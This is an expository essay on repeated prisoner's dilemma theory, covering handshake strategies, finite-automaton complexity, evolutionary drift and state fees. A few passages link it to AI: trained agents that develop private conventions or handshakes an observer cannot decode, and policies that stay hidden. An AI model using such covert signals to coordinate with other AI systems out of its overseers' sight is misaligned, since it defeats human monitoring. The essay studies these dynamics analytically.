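In a repeated game, players can use their opening moves as the signal and punish cheats afterwards. A program called Collective Strategy cooperates in round 1 and defects in round 2. If the opponent has done the same, it cooperates until the opponent defects, and otherwise it defects forever. At δ = 0.9, two copies earn 28.2 points each, slightly less than the 30 that two Tit for Tat players earn. Newcomers to a population of these programs do badly:

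| Newcomer | Its score against Collective Strategy |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.0 |
| Tit for Tat | 11.1 |
| Always defect | 14.0 |
| Copies the handshake, then always defects | 15.2 |

The first row matters most because it shows that unconditional cooperators can't drift into a population of Collective Strategy players as they can into one of Tit for Tat players. Every game begins with a handshake, which they fail. The handshake is much less useful for getting into a population of strangers. A lone Collective Strategy player among Tit for Tat players earns 15.6, while they earn 30 from one another.

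In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern among many more strategies. They matched 164 strategies in pairs, in populations of 2 to 14 players. At each step, the simulation copied one player, favouring high scorers, and removed another at random, until only one strategy was left. The strategies that best resisted invasion used handshakes. The best invaders had been bred for high total scores, and strong invaders were generally cooperative strategies that retaliated but never defected first.

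Knight and colleagues also evolved three automata to take over populations, each starting as half the population. Two of them developed handshakes that nobody had programmed. One opens by cooperating twice and then defecting, and afterwards cooperates with any opponent that did the same. The other opens by cooperating and then defecting, and refuses to cooperate with almost every opponent except its own copies and two programs that open in a similar way. The third developed no handshake. It was the only one that evolved with noise, which can garble a signal, but one automaton isn't enough to show that noise was the reason.

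These results show that selection can produce secrecy without anyone intending it, but not that secrecy needs much complexity. Collective Strategy fits into a four-state machine, and someone could soon spot the password by comparing a few accepted openings with a few rejected ones. If each state is penalized, even four may be too many, and some handshakes never get started. The private conventions that small neural networks develop when they train together, which a later section examines, can be much harder to decode.

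Agents may not even need a shared password to treat some opponents differently from others. Neuroscience News' *Rethinking the Prisoner's Dilemma* reports simulations by Alexander Feigel and Alexandre Morozov in which cooperation evolved because individuals recognised particular opponents and treated them differently. The cue could be an opponent's appearance or its pattern of behaviour. The rule can be very simple, but to an observer who can't see the cue, the agent will seem kind to some and harsh to others for no apparent reason.

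### How far the race can run

*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) proves that in one important case a slightly better model of the opponent doesn't win, so the race to build better models need not go on forever. Two automata repeatedly play a zero-sum game, and the number of states each may have grows without limit. Even if the larger machine's number of states is a polynomial of the smaller one's, such as its square or cube, the average payoff approaches the value of the one-shot game. In matching pennies that value is zero, so the extra states give no advantage in the limit.

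Neyman's proof also gives the smaller player a strategy. Before the game, this player, who has n states, tosses a coin n times, keeps the results secret, and plays them in order, over and over. A rival with m states can be in at most m different states when a cycle begins, so it has at most m ways of guessing the whole cycle. Each way is very unlikely to do much better than chance. For example, the probability of guessing at least 600 of 1,000 fair tosses correctly is about 1 in 7 billion. Even if the rival has a million states, the probability that any of its ways does this well is below 1 in 7,000. As n grows, the probability that a given way beats chance by such a margin shrinks exponentially, so a polynomial increase in the number of ways can't make up for it.

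The protection fails when the rival's number of states is exponential in n. In matching pennies, a rival with rather more than 2ⁿ states can guess at the cycle, try again whenever a guess fails, and eventually win almost every round. 2ⁿ is only 1,024 for a ten-state machine, but it has 302 digits for a machine with 1,000 states.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because counting states greatly exaggerates the advantage the rival needs. A computer with n bits of working memory can be in 2ⁿ different states. If the player repeats a list of 1,000 coin tosses, a rival needs only about 125 bytes of memory to record the list as it is played and predict the next cycle. The recording automaton has an astronomical number of states because it must be able to store any list, while the player only has to read out one. So the theorem gives a small fixed program little protection against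 a large AI system. The program is safe if its cycle is longer than the rival can record or than the game lasts, or if it has a real source of randomness and doesn't need a cycle.

Ben-Porath's result also describes what the smaller machine can secure if it plays optimally, which a trained agent may not do. The player who chooses heads 60% of the time, for example, loses to a machine with a single state. Neyman shows that in games that aren't zero-sum, each player can still secure roughly what it could guarantee itself in a single round, again provided no rival is exponentially larger. In the prisoner's dilemma that is 1 point a round, which a player can get by always defecting. The theorem doesn't determine how the players divide the points above that, so it doesn't rule out Axelrod's bully.

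The secrecy of the coin tosses is essential. Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, study a model without secrecy, in which each player commits to a repeating sequence of moves. They measure computing power by the length of the repeating part. If one player's sequence repeats every 100 moves and the other's every 101, each position in one meets each position in the other equally often over time. Only the overall proportion of heads then matters, and neither player can gain more than about 0.01 a round by changing sequence. If both repeat every 100 moves, each can choose a sequence that beats the other's every round, so one of them always wants to change.

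Li and Deng then let players pretend to be weaker by choosing a shorter sequence, and no stable outcome remains in matching pennies. The more powerful player can always shorten its sequence to fit the opponent's, which gives the opponent a reason to change again. This instability depends on the players having no private randomness. Li and Deng suggest that the setup suits language models, whose weights stay fixed while they are in use. Unlike these players, though, a language model can still respond to the moves it has seen so far.

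A long memory also has limited value against an opponent with a short one. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and *From extortion to generosity* (2013) applies it to evolving populations. Against a player who responds only to the previous round, an agent could replace any long-memory strategy with a one-round strategy without changing either player's average payoff. A long memory can help the agent identify its opponent, but once it has done so, a one-round rule does just as well. Longer memory may still change what an agent earns against its own copies, which is where handshakes get their advantage.

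Long memory can even be a handicap when too many others have it. Science News' *Short memory can be good strategy* describes simulations in which players with long memories did well at first and multiplied. Once they became common enough, their collective behaviour began to swing back and forth. Players with short memories noticed the swings sooner and profited from them. The short-memory players remained a minority, but the long-memory players never eliminated them.

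Whether the race stops can also depend on how easily agents can see one another's abilities. In *Three steps ahead*, Heller (2015) lets players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma choose how many rounds in advance they learn when the game will end. Longer foresight lets a player defect before its opponent does. But a player known to have short foresight is a safer partner, so a more far-sighted opponent who recognises this will cooperate for an extra round. If players only sometimes see each other's foresight, these two effects can balance. Some players then look one step ahead and the others three, and nobody gains by looking further, even if doing so carries no penalty. They can also follow a simple rule while the end is uncertain, defecting only if the two players made different moves in the previous round. The balance fails if players almost never see each other's foresight, because short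 foresight then brings too little benefit. It also fails if they almost always see it, because they then race towards longer foresight and earlier defection.

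## The view that selection has no fixed direction

A policy earns more by being clear when co-players learn from it and by being secretive when they would exploit it. Some theorists accept this but doubt that either effect produces a long-run trend. They think a population can settle for a while on almost any kind of policy, simple or complex, until chance moves it to another. The economist Matthijs van Veelen and the computer scientist Julián García have worked out this argument in detail.

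### Equilibria of every size

The argument starts from the folk theorem, which gives patient players a huge range of equilibria. These are easy to build. Both players follow some agreed pattern of play, and each responds to any departure from it by defecting forever. Suppose the pattern is to cooperate in every twentieth round and defect in all the others. A player who defects in a cooperative round gains 2 points at once, but loses the 2 extra points that each later cooperative round would have brought. The next of those rounds takes place with probability δ²⁰, so keeping to the pattern is at least as good when

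2(δ²⁰ + δ⁴⁰ + δ⁶⁰ + …) ≥ 2, or δ²⁰ ≥ 1/2.

That means a δ of about 0.966, or games of about 29 rounds on average. If the players cooperate in every round instead, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/2, which is the threshold for grim trigger.

Grim trigger has two states. The strategy that cooperates every twentieth round needs 21, one for each position in the cycle and one for the punishment. At the same δ, any other pattern also works if its cooperative rounds are never more than 20 apart. The players could follow an irregular sequence thousands of rounds long, which would take a machine with thousands of states. The folk theorem therefore allows both simple and complex equilibria and does not imply that either kind is more likely.

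### A way out of every equilibrium

When there are no errors or complexity costs, no pure strategy (one that never randomises) is evolutionarily stable, so evolutionary stability can't narrow the choice among pure strategies. García and van Veelen trace this result to a 1984 paper by Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein. Two copies of a pure strategy always play the same way against each other, so most possible histories never occur. A mutant that differs only in how it would respond to one of those histories earns the same as everyone else, so selection can't remove it. Errors and complexity costs can both break such ties, as later sections explain.

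Ties matter because they can open the way to an indirect invasion, as in the earlier example. Copies of Tit for Tat never use their punishing state against each other, so an unconditional cooperator, a mutant without that state, ties with them and can spread by chance. At δ = 0.9, rare defectors start to multiply once these mutants exceed four-ninths of the population.

Even then, the defectors may not take over. As they spread, they hurt unconditional cooperators, who earn 0 against them, more than Tit for Tat players, who earn 9. Under the replicator equation, Tit for Tat recovers if unconditional cooperators made up less than eight-ninths of the population when the first defectors arrived. Above eight-ninths, too few Tit for Tat players remain, and everyone ends up defecting.

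Drift this large is unusual but not extremely rare. If a population replaces one player at a time, the chance that a single harmless mutant ever grows to k copies is 1/k. In a population of 100, its chance of passing four-ninths of the population is 1 in 45, and its chance of passing eight-ninths is 1 in 89. In a population ten times as large, each mutant is a tenth as likely to reach the same share, but ten times as many mutants appear. A large population is therefore no safer from this kind of drift, although the drift takes longer.

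Defecting populations have a way out too. García and van Veelen's example uses two variants of Tit for Tat. Suspicious Tit for Tat defects first and then copies its opponent, so among defectors it always defects and can spread by chance. Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat cooperates in the first two rounds whatever happens and then copies. Its second cooperative move lets it overlook a suspicious partner's opening defection, and the two cooperate from then on. At δ = 0.9, the scores are:

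| Score of the strategy on the left | Against always defect | Against Suspicious Tit for Tat | Against Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 10 | 10 | 17.6 |
| **Suspicious Tit for Tat** | 10 | 10 | 32 |
| **Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat** | 8.1 | 27 | 30 |

Once suspicious players exceed about 10% of the population, a rare Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat player earns more than 10 points and multiplies. The defectors then die out, because suspicious players outscore them whenever cooperative players are present. The population ends up with about 89% Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat and 11% Suspicious Tit for Tat, and everyone earns about 29.7 points.

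The complexity of the common policy falls and rises along these routes. Cooperation breaks down as two-state Tit for Tat gives way to one-state unconditional cooperation and then to one-state defection. It returns through a two-state strategy and then a three-state one. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) describes this as the typical pattern, with paths into cooperation requiring more complex strategies and paths out of it often involving simpler ones.

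*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that when δ is large enough, a harmless mutant can drift into any equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and give a second mutant an advantage. This holds whether the equilibrium strategy cooperates with its copies or defects. The proof covers all deterministic strategies, even those no computer could run, so a cleverer policy can't prevent this.

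### Populations that keep moving

García and van Veelen ran simulations to see whether populations would take these paths. Each population started with one-state machines that always defected. In every generation, the machines met in random pairs and left offspring in proportion to their scores. One offspring in 10,000 mutated by gaining a state, losing one, or changing a move or a transition. A machine could have any number of states. When games averaged four rounds and the temptation payoff was 4 instead of 5, populations of 512 and 1,024 kept cycling between cooperation and defection.

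To check whether the common strategy was an equilibrium, García and van Veelen used an algorithm that finds the best reply to any machine. Large populations were almost always at an equilibrium. When populations of more than 500 left one, they did so through an indirect invasion over 80% of the time, and up to 100% of the time in populations of 1,000. The increase is expected, because a harmful mutant can take over only by chance, and this becomes extremely unlikely as the population grows. These results are good evidence that populations actually take the paths in the proof.

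These simulations are much weaker evidence about complexity. Large machines slowed the simulation down, so García and van Veelen set the chances of gaining and losing a state to stop machines from growing indefinitely. Without such a limit, evolving programs tend to accumulate parts that have little effect on their behaviour, which computer scientists call bloat. The internal workings of a population's machines could therefore become harder to interpret while the population's behaviour stayed just as simple.

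The length of a simulation also affects whether it seems to show a trend. A harmless mutant that takes over by chance needs, on average, roughly twice as many generations as there are players. In 1987, Axelrod evolved populations of 20 strategies that could remember three rounds. His runs lasted 50 to 150 generations, which was long enough for such a takeover. He saw many strategies resembling Tit for Tat, but he also saw cooperation collapse and recover. In 1993, David Fogel evolved populations of 100 machines, mostly for 200 generations. Cooperation emerged, but García and van Veelen point out that the runs were too short to show whether it would also collapse. One could easily conclude from runs this short that evolution favours reciprocity.

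Much simpler models also produce cycles. In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied finite populations with only three strategies, which were always defect, Tit for Tat and always cooperate. They subtracted a small amount from Tit for Tat's payoff for its complexity. The populations cycled from defection to Tit for Tat to unconditional cooperation and back to defection. Unconditional cooperators could replace Tit for Tat without relying on drift because their payoff was slightly higher.

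Defection is the only strict equilibrium in that model, meaning the only one where any player who switched strategies would earn less. In an infinite population, a few Tit for Tat players would therefore die out. In a small population, chance can produce enough of them to survive. For example, with ten-round games and a fee of half a point, three Tit for Tat players in a population of 20 earn more than the defectors. Imhof and colleagues found that a population can spend nearly all its time at Tit for Tat, though it never stays there permanently.

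A population can go through a similar cycle but spend most of its time at a different strategy. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) modelled 100 players who made errors in 1% of their moves. The players could use the same three strategies or a fourth, Anti-Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates only after the opponent defects. The population again tended to go from defection to Tit for Tat to unconditional cooperation and back, sometimes passing through Anti-Tit-for-Tat. But in the paper's worked example, always defect was the most common strategy. Baek and colleagues calculated that a single Tit for Tat mutant had a 1.3% chance of taking over a population of defectors, barely more than the 1% chance of a mutant with no advantage. On average, about 77 such mutants would have to appear before one succeeded, so the population stayed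 at defection for a long time.

### Learning that never settles

Individual learners can also keep changing indefinitely. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2013), Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer modelled pairs of players who repeatedly chose among many possible moves. Each game had randomly drawn payoffs that then stayed fixed, and both players gradually shifted towards moves that had paid well. Players who forgot old payoffs quickly settled on a single outcome. When players had long memories, those with similar interests settled on one of many stable outcomes, while those with opposed interests often never settled. Their behaviour was chaotic, so tiny differences at the start grew until the players' later moves were impossible to predict.

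Learning or evolution can be chaotic even in a simple game. *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (2017) used the replicator equation, with errors and mutation added, to study four strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma: always cooperate, always defect, Tit for Tat, and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, which repeats its last move if it earned one of the two higher payoffs and otherwise switches. None of these strategies needs more than two states, but at some costs of cooperation their shares of the population changed chaotically. Three strategies could not have produced chaos under an equation of this kind, because only two of their shares can vary independently, and a smooth system with two variables can settle down or cycle but can't be chaotic.

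A population can therefore be unpredictable even when its policies are simple. An observer who fully understood all four strategies still couldn't forecast which would be common in the distant future. In Galla and Farmer's model, a player's policy at any moment is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and only the way the list changes is chaotic. Conversely, a population could stay for a long time at the 21-state equilibrium described above, with constant average behaviour but every player following a long rule.

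The distinction also matters for trained AI agents. Once a developer freezes an agent's weights, its policy stops changing and may be quite simple, but chaos during training makes it hard to predict which policy that will be. If the agents keep learning after release, their policies can keep changing, and an accurate description of one may soon be out of date.

### Which way the averages lean

A process that never settles can still favour one side on average. Van Veelen and Garcia (2010) make this point about their own theory in *In and Out of Equilibrium*, where they expect populations to be, on average, "(somewhat) reciprocal and (reasonably) cooperative". A cooperative equilibrium has to punish defection, since defectors would otherwise take over at once. A defecting population can become cooperative only through strategies that reward cooperation.

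The worked examples seem to favor the same direction. In a population of 100, Suspicious Tit for Tat has to drift to only 11 copies before the population can leave defection, while unconditional cooperators have to reach 89 copies before defectors can take over completely without further luck. But this comparison leaves out how often the necessary mutants appear. Changing one transition turns Tit for Tat into an unconditional cooperator, while turning a one-state defector into Suspicious Tit for Tat requires a new state and a transition leading to it. The direction the population tends to move therefore depends on how new strategies arise as well as on the payoffs.

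Other research supports this. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) found that intermediate mutation rates raise the long-run level of cooperation. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, show that a modeller's choice of strategies can also affect how much cooperation evolves. They criticise the usual set of always cooperate, always defect and Tit for Tat because two of the three are cooperative, so even random change would produce a lot of cooperation. In a population of 20, they compared this set with the full set of eight strategies that have a fixed first move and then respond only to the opponent's last move. Cooperation still evolved with the full set, but somewhat less than with the usual three.

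The choice matters much more in games where players decide whom to help by reputation. García and Traulsen compare two versions, each with 50 players. In one, everyone judges others by the same social norm and players choose among four rules for whom to help, which leads to high cooperation. In the other, players also choose among 16 norms, for 64 combinations, and cooperation collapses. Players who behave the same way under different norms earn the same payoffs, so the norms drift until they no longer support cooperation.

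García and van Veelen conclude that how agents explore new strategies matters more than how sophisticated the strategies are. This convincingly explains why cycles occur, but sophistication can still affect how much time a population spends cooperating. Baek and colleagues found that populations usually cooperate more when strategies can respond to their own last move as well as the opponent's. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift needs this extra information but has only two states, the same number as Tit for Tat. A little more memory can therefore increase cooperation a great deal without making policies much harder to describe.

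Some policies may also last because other players can't safely find out how they work. Van Veelen and García simulated games that never end, in which a player could test a partner for as long as it liked without lowering its long-run average score. Yet cooperation stayed below 100% even when complexity carried no penalty. They attribute this to strategies that cooperate only part of the time and respond to certain unexpected moves by defecting forever. A mutant that tested such a strategy for ways to get more cooperation could trigger the permanent punishment. This threat discouraged the experiments that would have revealed the rule, so the rule stayed hidden without any selection for secrecy.

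None of this establishes an average level of complexity. If populations cooperate much of the time, their policies must often have at least two states, but the theory sets no upper limit on the number of states. When many strategies earn the same payoff, how common each becomes depends largely on how often mutation produces it. There are 64 ways to fill in the moves and transitions of a two-state machine, 5,832 for a three-state machine and over a million for a four-state machine, although many of these behave identically. A process that picked at random from all of them would mostly produce large machines, while one that made small changes to Tit for Tat would mostly produce small ones, at least at first.

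Developers who train AI agents by reinforcement learning control much of what mutation determines in these models. García and Traulsen note that training often depends on settings that have little to do with the game itself, such as how much an agent explores. If selection has no fixed direction, developers who repeat the same training from different starting points should sometimes get policies that earn similar rewards but differ greatly in complexity. Changing how the agents explore should also shift the typical result, even if the payoffs stay the same. If repeated runs instead produced equally simple or equally complex policies regardless of starting point or exploration method, that would be strong evidence against this view.

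## What a cost on complexity selects for

Populations can drift among strategies that differ only in states they never use, because these strategies earn the same payoff. Deducting a small fee for each state breaks many of these ties. Economists have shown mathematically that even the smallest fee stops Tit for Tat from being an equilibrium, although it is a short, clear rule, and that cooperation can survive only in a less friendly form.

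### Why unused punishments disappear

Rubinstein's players want the highest average payoff in an endless game, and between machines that earn the same average, they prefer the one with fewer states. Every state counts against a machine in every round, even if the machine never enters it. *Finite rationality and interpersonal complexity in repeated games* (1988) gives a reason for counting states. After any history, a strategy leaves the player with a plan for the rest of the game, and the number of different plans equals the number of states in the smallest machine that can play the strategy. Tit for Tat, for example, leaves only two plans, "cooperate now, then copy" and "defect now, then copy".

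Two players who both use grim trigger cooperate forever, so neither machine ever enters its punishing state. Either player can delete that state, leaving a one-state machine that always cooperates, and still average 3 points a round. The same is true of two Tit for Tat players, so neither pair is a Nash equilibrium when each state reduces a player's payoff. Once one player has deleted the punishing state, the other can average 5 points a round by always defecting.

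Rubinstein's own solution, semi-perfect equilibrium, is stricter than Nash equilibrium. It requires that neither player can gain by replacing their machine at the start or in any later round. Players therefore keep only the states they will use again, so they can punish only with states that their machines also need for ordinary play.

Some threats use only states that the machine already needs. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (Muhammad and Joseph, 2026) describes a two-state machine that always defects after cooperating, then keeps defecting until its opponent cooperates. Two of these machines, one starting in each state, take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points each. If one player refuses to cooperate on its turn, the other machine stays in its defecting state, which it needs anyway for taking turns.

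Permanent mutual cooperation has no such protection, because each machine needs only a cooperating state. Rubinstein proves that every cycle mixing cooperation with some joint defection has a round in which a player can defect unpunished, even though the defecting states are in regular use. Suppose the players cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. The harshest punishment available is to send an offender straight to the defecting round. But a player who defects in the ninth round would reach that round next anyway, so the defection goes unpunished and brings 2 extra points in every cycle. The only outcomes left are permanent defection and cycles in which the players take turns exploiting each other.

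He compares this to institutions and human abilities that decay without regular use. Chen (2010) proposes a different equilibrium concept, in which a player doesn't simplify a machine if doing so would give others a reason to deviate. A grim trigger player would then keep the punishing state. That may describe players who think ahead, but it doesn't describe selection, because a mutant without the state avoids the complexity penalty immediately, while the defectors who exploit it may not appear until much later.

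### Cooperation that opens with punishment

*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) requires each machine to be the best choice only at the start of the game. This makes mutual cooperation possible again, because players can keep their punishing states by using them once. As Hernández and Solan explain in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (2014), both players begin by defecting for many rounds, which takes each machine through all its punishing states. They then settle into their regular pattern, and any later deviation can send the machine back to the beginning. A player who deletes the punishing states can't get through the opening. Hernández and Solan suggest the opening works as a signal of strength.

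After the opening, though, each player could reduce complexity by switching to unconditional cooperation, which is why Rubinstein's stricter solution excludes these machines. They suit a program that its owner fixes before the game and cannot simplify during play.

When two copies play each other in a game with discounting, every cooperative equilibrium must open with defection. Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, and van Veelen and García both prove this. The proof depends on how much an opponent can expect to earn from each state of the machine onwards. These prospects improve after a joint defection, because the bad round is over, and get worse after a round of cooperation. If the machine reached the state with the worst prospects from another state, it must have been cooperating in that earlier state. But then the opponent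 could have defected in that round without being punished, since no state has worse prospects. So the worst state must be the starting state. Only a joint defection leads from worse prospects to better ones, so the machine must defect first.

The penalty on complexity also constrains the relative size of the two machines. Against a machine with *m* states, a player never needs more than *m* states to get the highest possible average payoff. The best it can do is follow the most profitable loop through the opponent's states, which takes at most one state of its own for each opponent state it visits. Since extra states are penalized, both machines have the same number of states in equilibrium, though that number may be large.

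The players must also change their moves at the same times. If one switched from cooperating to defecting while the other kept making the same move, the second player could use one fewer state by relying on the first player's switch to track its place in the sequence. Long-run play therefore consists either only of joint cooperation and joint defection, or only of rounds in which one player defects and the other cooperates. Under the usual payoffs, the players' averages are either equal or add up to 5. The pair (4.3, 1.01), which the folk theorem allows when there is no penalty on states, meets neither condition. Rubinstein and Abreu call this change a "striking discontinuity" because even a tiny penalty causes it.

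But the tiny fee doesn't make policies short. Rubinstein and Abreu show that players can still reach any mixture of joint cooperation and joint defection. If they cooperate in exactly 617 of every 1,000 rounds, each machine needs at least 1,000 states to track its place in the cycle. The fee removes unused states but leaves long, intricate routines in which every state is used.

The result also depends on how complexity is measured. Rubinstein called his own measure "very naive" and noted that one could also count the complexity of the transitions between states. *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity* (Banks and Sundaram, 1990) did include transitions, and Muhammad and Joseph report that this leaves only defection in every round. A machine that responds to its opponent's moves needs two different transitions from some state, one for each move the opponent might make, but in equilibrium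 the opponent always makes the expected move. Because the unused transition adds to the machine's complexity, the player drops it. The machine then plays the same sequence whatever the opponent does, and the best reply to that is to defect every time.

### How high the fee can go

Muhammad and Joseph calculate how large a fee each kind of behaviour can withstand. In their model, a player's utility is

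average payoff per round − λ × number of states,

where λ is the fee per state. For mutual cooperation they use what they call a password machine. It has *N* defecting states in a row, followed by one cooperating state. Each defection by the opponent moves the machine one step along the row. When it reaches the last state it cooperates, and it stays there for as long as the opponent cooperates too. Any other move sends it back to the beginning. Two copies defect *N* times and then cooperate forever, which gives each a utility of 3 − λ(*N* + 1).

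The main temptation is to switch to always-defect and pay for only one state. Always-defect earns 1 in each of the *N* defecting rounds and 5 when the password machine cooperates. The machine then starts again, so always-defect averages (*N* + 5)/(*N* + 1) before the fee. Keeping the password machine is at least as good when

3 − λ(*N* + 1) ≥ (*N* + 5)/(*N* + 1) − λ, or λ ≤ (2*N* − 2)/(*N*(*N* + 1)).

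| Opening defections (*N*) | States | Always-defect's average against the machine, before the fee | Highest fee at which the machine survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.80 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.36 | 0.16 |

A longer password leaves always-defect with fewer profitable rounds but adds to the fee, and a password of two or three defections is the best compromise. Muhammad and Joseph prove that no other pair of machines can sustain mutual cooperation at a fee above 1/3.

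The machine with a single opening defection is Tat for Tit, which did well in the simulations that Binmore cited against Axelrod. Under the usual payoffs it doesn't survive any fee, because always-defect also averages 3 against it and has one state fewer. Tat for Tit can survive a fee only if 2R is greater than T + P, and here both equal 6. If the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, always-defect averages only 2.5, and Tat for Tit survives fees of up to half a point.

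A machine with fewer states than the password machine can't give the password. To reach mutual cooperation, it has to defect *N* times while its opponent also defects, then cooperate. If it were in the same state in two of those *N* rounds, it would repeat itself and keep defecting forever. So it needs *N* different defecting states plus one that cooperates, which is exactly as many as the password machine has. The password therefore keeps out smaller machines even if everyone knows it.

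A lower fee permits more passwords and does not favour the shortest. At a fee of 0.1, every length from 2 to 17 defections gives an equilibrium, and at 0.01 every length from 2 to 197 does. The fee still limits complexity, but very loosely when it is low. Muhammad and Joseph show that a machine in any equilibrium can have at most 1 + (T − P)/λ states, which is 41 at a fee of 0.1 and 401 at 0.01.

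The turn-taking machines can remain in equilibrium at much higher fees than cooperators can. At the usual payoffs they do so until λ reaches 1, when it becomes worthwhile for a player to switch to unconditional cooperation. At a fee of 0.5, two players can take turns exploiting each other in equilibrium but can't cooperate in every round, although that would earn them more before the fee. Above a fee of 2, permanent defection is the only equilibrium. Muhammad and Joseph conjecture that this is already true above 1. They checked the conjecture for five sets of payoffs by trying every pair of machines with up to two states and searching among machines with three, but haven't proved it for larger machines. Turn-taking also needs the players to start in different states. Two identical copies of the machine end up defecting forever, so it is a poor candidate for a population in which everyone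 uses the same machine.

A cap on the number of states can preserve threats that a fee on states destroys. Neyman showed in 1985 that limits on complexity can support cooperation even when both players know which round is the last. Suppose a game has 100 rounds. A player facing grim trigger does best by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, but a machine needs 100 states to count that far. If machines can have at most 50 states, any defection has to begin by round 50. It gains 2 points once and then loses 2 points in each of at least 50 later rounds, so two grim trigger players are in equilibrium. Neither gains by deleting its punishing state, because a cap doesn't penalize unused states. It therefore matters whether AI training is more like a cap or a fee.

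### Which equilibria evolution keeps

Two players who choose their machines deliberately could settle on any of these equilibria. Whether a population stays at one depends on which newcomers it can resist, and studies of nearly the same model reached opposite conclusions. Binmore and Samuelson (1991), in *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, found that only outcomes with the highest combined payoff are stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, a stable population therefore cooperates in all but an opening phase, as a population of Tat for Tit players can. Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, found that always-defect is the only evolutionarily stable strategy.

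Much of the disagreement comes from the order in which they compare an established strategy with a rare newcomer:

| Step | Binmore and Samuelson | Volij |
|---|---|---|
| Compare first | Payoff against the established strategy | Payoff against the established strategy |
| If that is a tie | Payoff against the newcomer | Number of states |
| If that is also a tie | Number of states | Payoff against the newcomer |

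Suppose a grim trigger player enters a population of defectors. It loses a point in the first round, but this doesn't affect its average in an endless game, so both strategies average 1 against defectors. Binmore and Samuelson break the tie by comparing how well the two do against grim trigger. Always-defect averages 1 and grim trigger averages 3, so the newcomer can invade. Volij instead breaks the tie by counting each strategy's states. Always-defect has one and grim trigger has two, so the defectors keep the newcomer out.

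Which answer is the better guide depends on the size of the fee and how common the newcomers are. If the fee is *k* per state and grim trigger makes up a share *x* of the population, defectors earn 1 − *k* and grim trigger players earn 1 + 2*x* − 2*k*. Grim trigger does better if *x* is more than *k*/2, which is 0.5% of the population for a fee of 0.01. Volij's order describes newcomers that are rarer than this, and Binmore and Samuelson's order describes newcomers that are more common. A single mutant exceeds this threshold in a population of 100 but falls far short in a population of 10,000, where the threshold is 50 players. Van Veelen and García likewise conclude that Binmore and Samuelson's concept fits small populations with low fees, and Volij's fits large populations with high ones.

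Volij gives an example in which the established strategy is cooperative. It has three states and cooperates until the opponent has defected twice, then defects forever. The newcomer has two states and defects until the opponent cooperates, then cooperates forever. The two strategies end up cooperating with each other, but two newcomers defect against each other forever. In Volij's order the newcomer invades because it is smaller, while in Binmore and Samuelson's it fails because it does badly against itself. Although the two orders give opposite results, the population would hardly change in this case, because with a complexity penalty of 0.01 the newcomer would spread to only 0.5% of the population and stop there.

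A more serious threat to cooperation, found in Volij's proof, is a machine that ignores what its opponent does. Any cooperative equilibrium machine can be changed so that it moves to the next state in its usual sequence however the opponent plays. The new machine has the same number of states and behaves identically with copies of the original, so a penalty on states can't stop it from spreading by drift. But it no longer responds to defection, so defectors can exploit it. Schlag calls such look-alikes "toothless", a term from Binmore and Samuelson. A penalty on states therefore removes unused states but doesn't prevent defectors from invading indirectly, after these machines have spread.

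In Schlag's model, which combines the replicator equation with a fee per state, always-defect is accordingly the only pure strategy that can resist every small invasion. That protection can be thin. At the usual payoffs, grim trigger starts to displace defectors once its share of the population exceeds

(1 − δ + *k*)/(3δ − 1).

For δ = 0.9, the threshold is 11.8% at a fee of 0.1 and 6.5% at a fee of 0.01. For δ = 0.99 and a fee of 0.01, it is about 1%. If δ stays at 0.9, the threshold never falls below 5.9%, however small the fee, because grim trigger still loses the first round against every defector. Van Veelen and García prove that every newcomer faces such a threshold, and that it disappears only if the fee goes to zero in a game that never ends.

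Schlag also found that machines that test their partners can keep toothless machines rare. These testers defect in the first two rounds. If the partner doesn't retaliate, they keep defecting, and if it does, they cooperate from then on. Testers exploit toothless machines but do worse against Tat for Tit than Tat for Tit does against itself. When games are long, the fee is low enough and a few testers are present, a population dominated by Tat for Tit and its retaliating look-alike returns to cooperation after a disturbance. In Schlag's example, which uses payoffs of 5, 3, 0 and −1, this works as long as these two make up more than about seven-eighths of the population. The result doesn't apply under the usual payoffs, because Tat for Tit only ties with always-defect before the fee.

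Cooper (1996), in *Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity*, replaced Binmore and Samuelson's tie-breaking rule with a finite penalty on complexity. If the penalty is small enough, neutrally stable strategies can produce average payoffs arbitrarily close to any level between permanent defection and full cooperation. Cooper attributed the difference from Binmore and Samuelson's result to the kind of penalty. Volij more convincingly attributes it to the stability test. With either kind of penalty, the standard test of neutral stability gives Cooper's result, and the standard test of evolutionary stability leaves only always-defect. Cooper found more stable strategies because a neutrally stable strategy can coexist with others that behave the same way and do equally well, which Volij's stricter test forbids.

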